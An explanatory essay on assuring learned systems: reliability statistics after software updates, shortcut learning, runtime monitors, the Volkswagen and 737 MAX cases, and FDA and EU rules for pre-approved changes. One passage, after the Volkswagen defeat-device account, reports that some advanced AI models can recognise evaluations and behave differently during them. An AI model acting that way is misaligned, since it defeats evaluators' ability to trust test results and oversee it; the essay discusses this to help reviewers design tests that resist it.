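A sensible response is to rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite UK nuclear industry guidelines that never allowed assessors to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. A tester can check a failure rate of that size with about 30,000 trials without a failure, and separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the protection.

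Frequent updates make the problem worse because a record of safe use builds up only while the system stays the same. If the developer releases a new version every three months, 10,000 copies running day and night without a failure log about 22 million hours on each version. The 3/n rule then puts an upper bound of about one in 7 million hours on that version's failure rate.

### How much of the old record carries over

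IEC 61508, an important standard for safety-related electronic systems, comes close to requiring developers to start collecting evidence from zero after every update. According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, it accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They think one can reasonably object that this is too strict. A small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, though it is difficult to calculate how much weight to give it.

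In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) give a method for assessing the reliability of a replacement that is "thought-to-be-better" than the old system. The method combines what the reviewer knows about the old version's failure rate with the reviewer's confidence that the new version is no worse. It otherwise assumes the worst case consistent with those two beliefs.

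Suppose the reviewer knows that the old version fails once in 1,000 demands and is 90% confident that the new one is no worse. Nothing limits how bad the new version could be if that confidence is misplaced, so the worst case is that it fails every time. The expected failure rate is then

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009

which is about a hundred times the old rate, even though the reviewer is fairly sure the update is harmless.

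A short test removes most of this pessimism, because a version that always fails would fail on the first run. Littlewood and colleagues give an example in which the reviewer also has some doubt about the old version and is only 99% confident that it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. The worst-case expected failure rate for the new version starts at 0.11, falls to 0.005 after 10 failure-free runs, and reaches 0.00104 after 1,000. Further testing lowers the rate almost no further, and it can never fall below 0.001, because the reviewer believes only that the old version is at least that good and the new one is no worse. Both beliefs would be true if each version failed exactly once in 1,000 demands.

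To claim more, the reviewer needs more information about the old version, such as a probability for every failure rate it might have. Littlewood and colleagues calculate examples for an old version that fails about once in 1,000 demands on average. If the reviewer is 90% confident that the new version is no worse, 100,000 failure-free runs support an expected failure rate of about one in 8,800. The formula behind the 3/n rule, which ignores the old version, requires only 40,394 runs for that figure at 99% confidence. If the reviewer is certain that the new version is no worse, 100,000 failure-free runs support a rate of about one in 38,000, for which the same formula requires about 175,000.

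Littlewood and colleagues emphasise that they chose these numbers arbitrarily, and the comparison is between an expected rate and a 99% bound, which are different kinds of claim. Still, 10% doubt about the update made the old record useless for supporting a demanding claim. The record helps more with a modest claim. In the same example, with 90% confidence in the update, 1,000 clean runs support an expected rate of about one in 1,550, where the standard formula would require about 7,100 clean runs. Past use of version 1.0 is therefore good evidence that version 1.1 is about as reliable, but poor evidence that it is much more reliable.

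Littlewood and colleagues prove that reusing the old version's range of likely failure rates as the starting belief about the new one is optimistic, even when the reviewer is certain that the update is an improvement. Suppose the old version had either a gross fault or no fault. The update may have turned a gross fault into a subtle one, which would be an improvement but could easily go undetected in a long test. A reviewer who reuses the old belief overlooks this possibility, and so concludes from a long clean test that the new version has no fault. In the example where the reviewer is certain of improvement, reusing the old belief gives an expected failure rate of about one in 112,000 after 100,000 clean runs, while the cautious calculation gives one in 38,000.

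The calculations all depend on the reviewer's confidence that the update is no worse. Salako and colleagues suggest that this confidence could rest on the developer having fixed known defects, used better methods, or added an independent safety monitor. Each of these grounds is open to doubt. Bug fixes sometimes introduce new bugs, for example, and a good process can produce an unusually poor product. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had quantified this confidence.

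These grounds apply poorly to retraining, because it can change more than the one known defect. The best support for the updated version is probably a comparison with the old one on the same scans. If the scans include 930 strokes, the comparison can show that the update misses about as many strokes as before, but a new failure that affects one patient in 5,000 could easily go undetected.

### When good results mislead

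A model can get the right answers for the wrong reasons. Suppose a hospital scans its most urgent patients in the emergency department, on a machine that prints a small mark in the corner of every image. Most scans that show a stroke will then have the mark. A model trained on the hospital's scans to detect strokes may learn to look for the mark as well as the blocked vessel, because doing so reduces its errors. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut.

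Setting aside some of the hospital's patients for testing doesn't expose the shortcut, because their scans carry the same marks. The tool passes, then performs worse at a hospital whose scanners don't print them. A reviewer can ask the developer to blank out the marked corner, to report results for each scanner separately, or to test on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data. The first two checks work only if somebody suspects the mark. Scans from other hospitals can expose shortcuts that nobody thought of, so they are more useful than the same number of extra scans from the original hospital.

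Shortcuts arise by accident, but a manufacturer can also build a product to pass its test. In the best-known case, Volkswagen did so with diesel cars. Regulators measured exhaust gases in a laboratory, where each car ran on rollers through a fixed, published sequence of speeds. Researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that two Volkswagen models that had passed the laboratory test emitted many times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

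Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them, but California's regulator tested the cars again and still found high emissions. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars contained software that recognised the test. It used signals such as speed, air pressure, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is tested on rollers. The emission controls worked fully during a test, but the software reduced them on the road, where emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

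The laboratory's instruments were accurate, and the cars it tested were real. A thousand more laboratory tests would have produced a thousand more passes, and the 3/n rule would have given a low upper bound on how often the cars exceeded the limit in laboratories. But the test did not resemble ordinary driving, and repeating it would not have changed that. Regulators could have found the software by examining it if they had known to look, but the first sign of a problem came from a measurement on the road.

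Volkswagen's engineers wrote the test detection deliberately. A learned system could acquire something similar without anyone intending it, if its training rewards one behaviour in situations that look like tests and another elsewhere. Recent research has found that some advanced AI models can often distinguish evaluations from ordinary use, and sometimes behave differently when they do. This is mainly a concern for general-purpose models. There is no reason to expect a stroke tool that only measures vessels to treat tests differently, although it may still perform better on tidy, carefully selected test scans than on the hospital's usual ones.

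Reviewers can make a test harder to recognise by drawing cases from ordinary use, keeping the schedule and the cases secret, and running the test on the installed product instead of a specially prepared copy. A hospital could add old scans, whose diagnoses are known, to the tool's normal workload, with staff ready to intercept the resulting alerts. If the tool does clearly worse on those scans than on the developer's test set, the reviewer should ask why before relying on the developer's figure.

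## Which operating parameters should be approved?

No practical test can show that a system will almost never fail, so a reviewer also needs to limit the harm it can do when it fails. A system's *operating parameters* are the settings and limits within which it may act. A reviewer can read them, and often check them, without understanding the learned model. They fall into five groups, shown here with examples for the stroke tool and a parcel-delivery drone.

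| Group | Stroke tool | Delivery drone |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted inputs and conditions of use | CT angiograms of adults, from listed scanners | Daylight, with wind below a set speed |
| Decision thresholds | The score at which the tool sends an alert | How certain the drone must be that a landing spot is empty |
| Limits on the size, speed or reach of actions | May message the specialist on call but not cancel or reorder scans | Maximum speed, height and distance from base |
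| Fallback and human takeover | Reports that it cannot read a scan, which stays in the radiologist's normal queue | Lands if it loses its connection; an operator can take control |
| Limits on what the system may learn or change | Developer may retrain the model but not add a new kind of scan | May update its map but not its speed limit |

A limit does little unless something enforces it. Even if the manual restricts the stroke tool to adults, a technician can still send it a child's scan by mistake. Software that reads the patient's age from the file and rejects children's scans would prevent this. For each limit, the reviewer should ask whether software, a person, or nobody enforces it.

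The limits on learning protect all the other operating limits. If the drone can raise its own speed limit because faster deliveries score better in training, the reviewer's approval of that limit lasts only until the next update. The speed limit should therefore be in a separate component that learning cannot change. A developer can also write such restrictions into a plan that the regulator approves in advance.

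### What a threshold does

Suppose the stroke tool scores each scan from 0 to 100 and sends an alert at 50 or above. Of 1,000 scans, 50 show a stroke. At this threshold, the tool has its usual sensitivity of 87% and specificity of 89%. Suppose the developer could raise the sensitivity to 92% by lowering the threshold to 45, but this would reduce the specificity to 82%.

| Alert at | Strokes caught | Strokes missed | False alerts |
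|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 44 | about 6 | about 105 |
| 45 | 46 | 4 | 171 |

Before rounding, the lower threshold catches 2.5 more strokes and raises 66.5 more false alerts, or about 27 false alerts for each extra stroke. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the hospital. If radiologists read every scan within minutes, they will soon find the strokes the tool missed, and the extra alerts mostly waste the specialist's time. If scans wait until morning, catching two or three more patients may be worth many interruptions. Testing the model can't settle this, so somebody has to choose the threshold, and the reviewer can ask who chose it and why.

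Retraining can undo the choice even if nobody changes the threshold, just as longer vessel measurements changed the effect of the 60 mm threshold. Suppose a new version ranks the scans in the same order as the old one but scores each 5 points higher. The threshold is still 50, but scans that used to score as low as 45 now trigger an alert, so the tool catches 46 strokes and raises 171 false alerts.

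To restore the old behaviour, the developer would have to raise the threshold to 55. A rule that required approval only for changes to the threshold would delay this correction, even though it allowed the retraining that made the correction necessary to go ahead without approval.

The reviewer should therefore approve the threshold together with its effect, for example "50, at which the tool alerts on about 150 of these 1,000 reference scans". Running the new version on the same scans would show a jump to 217 alerts. Counting alerts doesn't require diagnoses, so this check is easy enough to repeat after every update, although checking whether the extra alerts are right does require them. The reviewer should also approve a separate count for each make of scanner. If retraining raises the scores on one make and lowers them on another, the total may stay at 150 while the tool misses more strokes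 in some hospitals.

### A simpler component that can say no

A *runtime monitor* is a separate component that checks a system during use and blocks or replaces actions outside the approved limits. Zheng and colleagues describe an established version, the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor checks a capable but unverified controller, with a simple, verified controller in reserve.

For example, a delivery robot might travel along a pavement at 3 metres per second. Engineers have verified that its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, and the monitor checks the robot ten times a second.

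1. The learned controller proposes an action, which is to continue at 3 metres per second.
2. The monitor calculates how much room the robot would need if it did this until the next check and then braked. It would travel 0.3 metres before the check. Its braking distance is v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a its deceleration, so 3²/(2 × 2) = 2.25 metres. In total it needs 2.55 metres.
3. The monitor compares this with the distance to the nearest obstacle. If the obstacle is 4 metres away, the action goes ahead.
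4. If the obstacle is only 2.5 metres away, the monitor rejects the action and the braking program takes over. The robot stops after 2.25 metres, with 25 centimetres to spare.

The monitor has to intervene while the fallback can still work. One check later, the robot would have had only 2.2 metres left and needed 2.25 metres to stop. The monitor could also substitute a milder action, such as a lower speed, instead of handing over to the braking program. Zheng and colleagues call this substitution shielding.

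The proof guarantees that the robot will not drive into the obstacle, whatever the learned controller proposes, as long as the obstacle stands still, the sensors measure distance and speed correctly, the brakes perform as verified, and every command to the motors passes through the monitor in time. The proof does not depend on the controller's weights, so it still holds after retraining, which is a great advantage to a reviewer who faces a new version every week. That advantage is lost if the monitor gets its distances from a learned vision model that the developer also retrains.

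The guarantee also covers only collisions. A robot that brakes at every lamp post satisfies it perfectly.

Some conditions are hard to meet. Zheng and colleagues note that if the vision system overlooks a pedestrian, the reasoning that follows can be formally correct but based on a false picture of the world. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) likewise stress in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* that such proofs apply to a mathematical model of the system, not to the system itself. For example, on ice the robot might slow by only 1 metre per second every second. It would then need 4.5 metres to stop, and the monitor would calculate that it was safe and let it drive into the obstacle.

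The threshold at which a monitor should step in often has to be found by testing, because no specification gives it. Zheng and colleagues recommend testing around known failures, but they call the result empirical evidence, not a guarantee. So even a monitor with a proven design may depend on a threshold with the same weaknesses as any other test result.

Safe components can also combine badly. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe an example in a self-driving car. Its planner chose a path, its safety system braked hard when the car strayed from that path towards an obstacle, and its steering controller limited how fast the wheel could turn at low speed, to protect the mechanism. On a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, the steering could not keep up with the path and the car headed for the barrier. The safety system then slowed the car, which restricted the steering further, and the car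 could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. An analysis traced the problem to an unfortunate choice of parameters for the shape of the planned paths, not to an inherent flaw in the software design. A reviewer who had approved each setting separately would have missed the problem.

Nobody can build such a monitor for the stroke tool's most important failure, a missed stroke. To catch one, the monitor would have to detect strokes itself, and then it would need the same evidence as the tool. A simple monitor can confirm that the scan is of the right type, that an answer arrived within five minutes and that the message reached the specialist. Only the radiologist who reads every scan can catch a missed stroke, and a person is a much less predictable fallback than a brake.

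### A limit that grew after the assessment

Boeing put a limit on an automatic action in its 737 MAX and relied on people to take over. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which performed the action, was conventional software that did not learn. When a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

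The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes how MCAS changed before certification. As first designed, it worked only at higher speeds and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016, programme managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. According to a newsletter article from the SCSC, a British club for safety engineers, the larger limit applied at low speeds and fell back to around 0.6 degrees as speed increased.

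The Indonesian investigators' final report, quoted in the Anchorage Daily News (2019), found that the new limit allowed "a much greater movement of the stabilizer" than the original safety assessment had specified. According to the House committee, an international panel of aviation authorities found that nobody had updated the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment to describe MCAS's expansion to low speeds. The SCSC article explains that Boeing considered the hazards less serious at low speed and so ran no further simulator tests of them.

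In those earlier simulator tests, The Daily Herald reports, Boeing's pilots experienced a single nose-down movement and recovered by pulling back on the control column. Nobody simulated a failed sensor, which is the failure that later occurred. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. In its review, the FAA (2020) explains that each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount regardless of its current position. If the sensor kept giving a false reading, MCAS issued another command five seconds after the pilot released the trim switch, with no limit on the total movement.

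In October 2018, MCAS activated more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610 before the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after another false sensor reading, killing 157. The larger limit was one of several causes. The Indonesian report also criticised Lion Air's maintenance, its pilots and the supplier of a component.

Boeing relied on pilots as the fallback and assumed that they would react within 4 seconds. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* explains that a failure that takes pilots at least 10 seconds to counter can count as "catastrophic" and require special safeguards. Boeing's 4-second assumption helped to put the failure in the milder "major" category. Yet in a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond and had found the outcome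 catastrophic. The House committee found that Boeing never gave this test result to the FAA.

Accounts partly differ on who knew about the larger limit. Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA about the expanded MCAS many times, and that FAA staff had seen it operate during flight tests. The US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff did know. But the certification engineers and the staff who approved the level of pilot training told him they did not, Courthouse News reports. He also found that Boeing had failed to submit certification documents detailing the change, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020).

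HSToday reports that the inspector general's office later reviewed the certification and concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The office blamed limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes. The process evidently did not ensure that when one number changed, every conclusion that relied on it was reviewed again. An assurance case would have listed the 0.6 degrees as an assumption, and if somebody had kept the document up to date, it would have been obvious that the redesign contradicted it.

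The repairs changed several operating parameters. MCAS now compares both sensors and can act only once each time they show a steep angle. According to the FAA, a new limit requires MCAS to stop moving the stabiliser while the pilots still have enough control of the aircraft's pitch under the current flying conditions. The FAA also required that safe flight after a stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure, so Boeing added a runtime monitor that detects and shuts down erroneous stabiliser commands from the flight computers.

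### Approval that widens with the evidence

The 737 MAX's managers widened a limit before they had evidence to support the change, and the evidence did not follow. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes reversing that order. Regulators would approve a system for particular pairs of use and context, and revise the list of pairs as evidence comes in. For the stroke tool, the first pair might be "extra alerts to a specialist" in "hospitals where radiologists read every scan". The tool would need separate evidence for a new use, such as deciding which scans radiologists read first, and for a new context, such as a hospital without a radiologist at night.

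The evidence comes from three stages of testing. In early-phase testing, developers work in a laboratory or with a mathematical model, while the design is still easy to change. In transitional testing, they take the system into the real world under close control and put it in situations where it is likely to fail, to find where its limits should be. In confirmatory testing, people use the system within the approved pairs while the developers watch for failures, including cases where it works as designed but users wanted something else. If something unexpected happens at any stage, the developers may have to return to an earlier one.

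Bakirtzis and colleagues illustrate this with a drone that lands wherever it is when it loses its wireless connection, which means it could land on a delivery robot below. They model the area as a grid in which the drone loses its connection with probability p₁ at each step and regains it with probability p₂. Early on, the designer knows neither number and might assume that they are equal. A program then finds the best flight plan for each value of this shared probability, and the drone delivers its parcel without hitting the robot at least about 93% of the time. If later tests show that p₁ and p₂ differ, the designer recalculates with two separate numbers.

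The model can then yield an operating limit, such as flying the drone only where p₁ is at most 0.15. A suburb might meet this limit, but a city might not, because concrete buildings block the signal. To meet it there, the developer could fit a better radio or put up more signal towers. If the city has flat roofs where the drone can land safely, the drone can avoid the robot whatever the values of p₁ and p₂. However, it may wait on a roof so long that its battery charge needs a limit too.

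The figure of 0.15 is attractive because an inspector can measure it on site without knowing how the drone's software works. But it rests on a very simple model, in which the robot moves at random and the drone's flight controls never fail. Bakirtzis and colleagues offer it as an illustration, and a 7% failure rate would be far too high for a real service.

Overseers can narrow a system's approved operating parameters as well as expand them. In *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth*, Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2024) give the example of a drone that starts in rural areas by day and later gains permission to fly over towns or at night. They would let overseers restrict or revoke permissions if performance declines or new risks appear. They compare the approach to drug regulation, where a new medicine usually starts with narrow approved uses.

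A drug stays the same from one trial to the next, but a drone that retrains every month may get permission for night flights based on the record of versions no longer in use. A regulator could ask for a new comparison before each expansion of the operating parameters, or count only evidence that does not depend on the learned model, such as measurements of signal strength.

### Systems without a speed limit

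A more basic objection is that drones are an easy case. Position, speed and signal strength are numbers, and a simple component can compare them with a limit. A general-purpose AI model writes text and code for purposes that its users choose, and no instrument measures whether a paragraph of advice will do harm. Zheng and colleagues concede that full verification of such models is still a long way off, and that for many open-ended tasks it is hard even to specify what to verify. They also point out that vehicles are harder than they look, because a rule like "maintain a safe distance" has no precise meaning until somebody states the conditions.

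The objection applies most strongly to limits on what a model may write, and less to limits on what it may do with other systems. If a company gives an AI assistant access to its email and bank account, ordinary software can stop the assistant from deleting files, paying anyone who is not on a list, or sending a message before an employee has approved it. These limits keep their meaning when the developer retrains the model. A cap of £50 per payment still allows 1,000 payments of £50, which is the same flaw that the limit on MCAS had, so limits need to apply to totals as well as to single actions.

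Limits on access do not ensure that the permitted actions are good ones. An assistant that can only answer questions can still tell a nurse the wrong dose. To guard against such mistakes, the reviewer has to rely on narrowing the use and testing the outputs. A hospital could approve a general-purpose model for drafting discharge letters that a doctor corrects, count the corrections, and later decide whether to allow referral letters too. This would be dynamic certification much as Bakirtzis and colleagues describe it, applied to one job at a time. It is much less useful for a public chatbot, because users decide how to use it and in what context after the reviewer has approved the chatbot.

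## Can a change be approved before it is made?

US law generally requires a developer to file a new submission with the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A company that retrains its stroke tool every quarter might have to file four a year. In a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP), the developer lists its intended changes and the tests each must pass, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the developer can make the listed changes without a new submission.

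The FDA proposed the idea in a discussion paper in 2019. Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the main US law on drugs and devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Section 515C exempts a change from needing a new submission if it is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The FDA may require the plan to include labelling, performance requirements, and a procedure for notification if the changed device does not work as intended.

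The FDA's current advice on these plans for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced a December 2024 edition in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three-part plan and example scenarios in the newer edition. Neither edition is binding, but a plan the FDA has authorised is.

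### What goes into a plan

The *description of modifications* lists the intended changes. The *modification protocol* explains how the developer will make, test and release each one, and the *impact assessment* covers their benefits and risks. A very short plan for the stroke tool might look like this.

| Part of the plan | What the developer might write |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the model every quarter to reduce false alerts; add scanners from two more manufacturers |
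| Protocol: data | Collect scans from 20 hospitals, confirm each diagnosis from later records, and take test scans from hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Protocol: retraining | Change the weights but not the architecture; start once 5,000 new scans have arrived |
| Protocol: performance tests | Rule out a 2-point loss of sensitivity, against both version 1.0 and the latest version; show a fall in false alerts |
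| Protocol: update procedure | Install overnight, send hospitals release notes, count alerts for each make of scanner, and restore the previous version if the count jumps |
| Impact assessment | Retraining may lengthen the vessel measurements and so change the effect of the 60 mm threshold; test the whole tool each time |

The FDA recommends that developers request advance approval for only a "limited number" of changes, each specific enough to test. "Improve the model" would be too vague. Suitable changes include retraining the model to improve its performance, adding new sources of the same kind of input, and extending its use to a group of patients for whom the developer previously had too little data.

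All planned changes must stay within the device's intended use. In one of the FDA's examples, software that checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes also learns to detect collapsed lungs, from the same images and with the same sensitivity and specificity. The manufacturer still needs to make a new submission before releasing this function because the plan did not include it.

Some lawyers consider the FDA too strict. FDA Law Blog's *Indeterminate Change* (2024), which discusses a companion draft on medical devices in general, argues that Congress meant plans to replace the supplements that manufacturers of approved devices must otherwise file. Since a supplement can cover a major change or a new intended use, it argues, a plan should be able to as well. The FDA set its limit because it believes it would usually struggle to judge in advance whether a device with a new use would remain safe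 and effective. This seems right for the stroke tool, since a test on blocked vessels doesn't show how well a future version would find bleeding.

Much of the protocol resembles learning assurance, except that the developer describes the work before doing it. The FDA also wants developers who reuse a test set to explain how they will avoid learning too much about it. The developer should compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version, to guard against a gradual decline in performance.

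The plan should commit the developer to recording any test failure it cannot resolve and not releasing the change. Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025) points out that only an "unresolvable" failure blocks the release. If the developer investigates and concludes that the cause was unrelated to the plan, it may run the test again. A repeat is reasonable if, say, a corrupted batch of images spoiled the first test. But suppose the test would pass an update that is worse by the full margin 5% of the time. If the developer always repeats a failed test once on new scans, the chance of passing such an update rises to almost 10%. A reviewer could ask for the plan to state which causes justify a repeat.

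The impact assessment should cover each change by itself and all of them together, because changes can interact. Sharper images from a new scanner and retraining on faint vessels might each lengthen the stroke tool's measurements by 3 mm. The tool might pass its tests after either change alone, but a combined shift of 6 mm could move many more scans across the threshold.

### From proposal to release

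The FDA gives the example of intensive care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The FDA uses letters instead of numbers, so suppose the software has a sensitivity of 90% and the manufacturer has chosen a non-inferiority margin of 2 percentage points.

1. In its original submission, the manufacturer proposes to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. To pass, a new version must raise significantly fewer false alarms, and the test must rule out a sensitivity below 88%.
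2. The FDA authorises the device together with the plan.
3. The manufacturer collects data and retrains the model as the protocol prescribes.
4. It tests the new version by the methods in the plan, and the version meets both criteria.
5. It updates the labelling, informs users, records the change in its quality system and releases the new version. It does not make a new submission.

In another outcome the FDA describes, retraining leaves the false alarm rate and sensitivity unchanged, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins and wants to add this to the device's indications for use. The plan contains no method for testing such predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new submission.

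Even a planned change may need further FDA review. In one example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to establish the correct answers by a different method from the one in the protocol. Because the manufacturer did not follow the protocol, it will have to go back to the FDA. Releasing the new version anyway would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA could seize it or seek an injunction.

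### What the FDA's reviewer sees

The reviewer sees the original device, its test results and the plan, but does not see the later versions, their training data or their test results before hospitals start using those versions. The manufacturer produces the evidence it would otherwise have submitted, but keeps it in its own records. It also decides whether a change is consistent with the plan, although it can ask the FDA if it is unsure.

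The FDA can still find out about later versions by inspecting the manufacturer's records or from reports of harm to patients. If the manufacturer makes a new submission for another reason, it should summarise the updates it has made under the plan. Even then, the FDA "does not intend to re-review the adequacy of modifications" that followed the plan, although it needs to understand how the current device performs.

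After two years of quarterly updates, the stroke tool would have reached version 1.8. The FDA's authorisation letter would identify the plan by title and version number, but the FDA might not have examined any of versions 1.1 to 1.8. US law takes some account of this. A competitor seeking clearance by showing that its product is equivalent to the stroke tool must compare that product with version 1.0. It can use version 1.8 only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later submission.

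The FDA recommends that the labelling tell users that the device has a plan. For each new version, it recommends that the manufacturer add what has changed, the data behind the change and how the device now performs.

### Updates that no person releases

The FDA calls an update manual if it requires a person's input, action, review or decision. It calls an update automatic if software implements it, and equates this with "continuous learning". The guidance covers both, but the FDA is more cautious about automatic updates. In the 2024 edition, it said it would consider predetermined change control plans for them, but noted "an additional degree of complexity" and suggested that manufacturers establish "boundaries or guardrails that define the range of automatic updates". Five of that edition's six example scenarios involve retraining, always by the manufacturer. Brown and Szewczyk report that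 the 2025 edition still covers automatic updates.

"Automatic" can mean either that a hospital's computer installs a version overnight that the developer has already tested and approved, or that the tool changes its own parameters during use. A tool that learns during use would also need software to run the acceptance test and keep or reject the new parameters. For the stroke tool, that software would need confirmed diagnoses, which may arrive days after the scan.

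The reviewer can still approve limits on how the tool may change. If the tool may only move its threshold between 55 and 65 mm, the developer can test it at several points in that range and show the reviewer how many strokes it would miss at each. This does not work for a range of permitted weights, because nobody can test more than a tiny share of the combinations. A continuously learning stroke tool that changed only its threshold would therefore be much easier to approve than one that changed its weights.

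### Few devices have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026), a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, counts the AI-enabled devices that have such a plan. According to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), the researchers used FDA databases to identify 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had an authorised plan. The FDA granted the first plan in the third quarter of 2023.

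Dabek and colleagues also checked what was reported about each of the 43 plans. They found a list of modifications for 90%, a modification protocol for 83%, a plan for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. All four were reported for 72%, or about 31 plans. The letter's title refers to public reporting, so the FDA may have seen parts that the public could not.

Among the plans that explained how users would hear about updates, 70% relied at least partly on revised labelling or instructions, and only 30% included writing to users directly. A hospital could easily miss a change that appears only in a revised manual.

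Dabek and colleagues think low use may be a missed opportunity to improve devices. They found that manufacturers with different levels of experience had managed to get plans authorised, and concluded that "unidentified barriers" remained. There are several possible explanations:

- The final guidance came out two years into the three-year period. Medtech Insight's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review* suggested that companies might wait and see.
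- Some manufacturers ask for too much. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes an FDA official, Paulsen, as saying that some "shoot for the moon" and try to change the intended use. The FDA can authorise a device after the manufacturer withdraws its plan, and a count of authorised plans would leave out such cases.
- Adding a plan to an existing product takes work. Baumhardt regrets that manufacturers cannot do so through a Special 510(k), a shorter submission for changes to their own devices.
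- Many developers may not intend to make changes that need a plan.

The 5.4% therefore doesn't show how many developers wanted a plan and failed to get one. It doesn't show how many devices are retrained on a schedule either, because a plan may cover only new scanners or other equipment.

### The European version

Under Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. The Act's 2024 text defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. The article also has an exemption, resembling a PCCP, for systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance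 and the technical documentation describes them. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and its duties for high-risk medical devices have not yet taken effect.

Planned updates to a stroke tool that its developer retrains every quarter are probably exempt too. The exemption mentions only systems that continue to learn, which may not include such a tool, but the definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes that the provider planned in the initial assessment.

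A bigger difference from the US is who examines the plan. The FDA reviews every PCCP, but an EU provider that assesses its own system can write the plan, accept it and later decide whether an update complies with it. A certification body would assess a stroke tool in a high enough risk class. The tool would also have to comply with EU medical device law, which requires a new conformity assessment for a significant change, according to RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*. So an update that is exempt under the AI Act could still need a new assessment.

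The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, has a stricter rule for some learned systems. A certification body must assess any safety component that uses machine learning and has "self-evolving behaviour", which could include a camera system that stops a robot arm when a person comes too close. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Cristal Standards' *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025) argues that the phrase covers even models that stop learning after training, because their behaviour also comes from learning and can be hard to predict.

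The article is weak support for the broad reading. It cites unnamed "expert interpretations" and appears beside advertisements for AI assurance services, which would sell better if more products needed an assessment. In ordinary English, a frozen model does not evolve itself. The Regulation also requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour, which makes little sense for a model that stays the same. Still, a manufacturer that wrongly adopts the narrow reading will have sold machines without a compulsory assessment. Until the EU clarifies the term, cautious manufacturers will probably send frozen models for assessment too.

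### When the hospital approves what the system has learned

RAPS describes an arrangement in which a hospital trains its own copy of a device. For example, a hospital that uses an AI tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, might start recording two more blood measurements. If the manufacturer has already shown that the tool can use these measurements, the hospital can train its copy on them, following the manufacturer's protocol and staying within its boundaries. The manufacturer remains responsible for the device.

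A person at the hospital can then decide whether each newly learned state of the model goes into clinical use, and may be able to restore an earlier state or the factory settings. RAPS distinguishes these decisions about the model's state from control during use. A doctor may be able to override a continuously learning device or stop it in an emergency even if nobody approved what it learned.

If the hospital goes beyond the manufacturer's boundaries, it takes on the manufacturer's legal responsibilities. It can go beyond them without adding a new function. RAPS gives the example of an AI system that reads the results of PCR tests on samples from plants, animals and people. A laboratory trains it further until it is especially good at reading coronavirus tests. Claiming that reading coronavirus tests is the system's purpose would be a significant change, because people expect better performance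 from a specialised product than from a general one.

Whether the hospital's reviewer can judge a new state depends largely on how many cases the hospital has. Suppose it scans 1,000 patients a year for strokes and 100 have a blockage. Even if it tests both states on the same scans, it would need a year and a half to collect the about 150 cases with a blockage required for a 5-point margin, and more than nine years to collect the 930 required for a 2-point margin. It also could not use those scans for training. If the model learns every month, the hospital can't use its own data to show that each new state is no worse.

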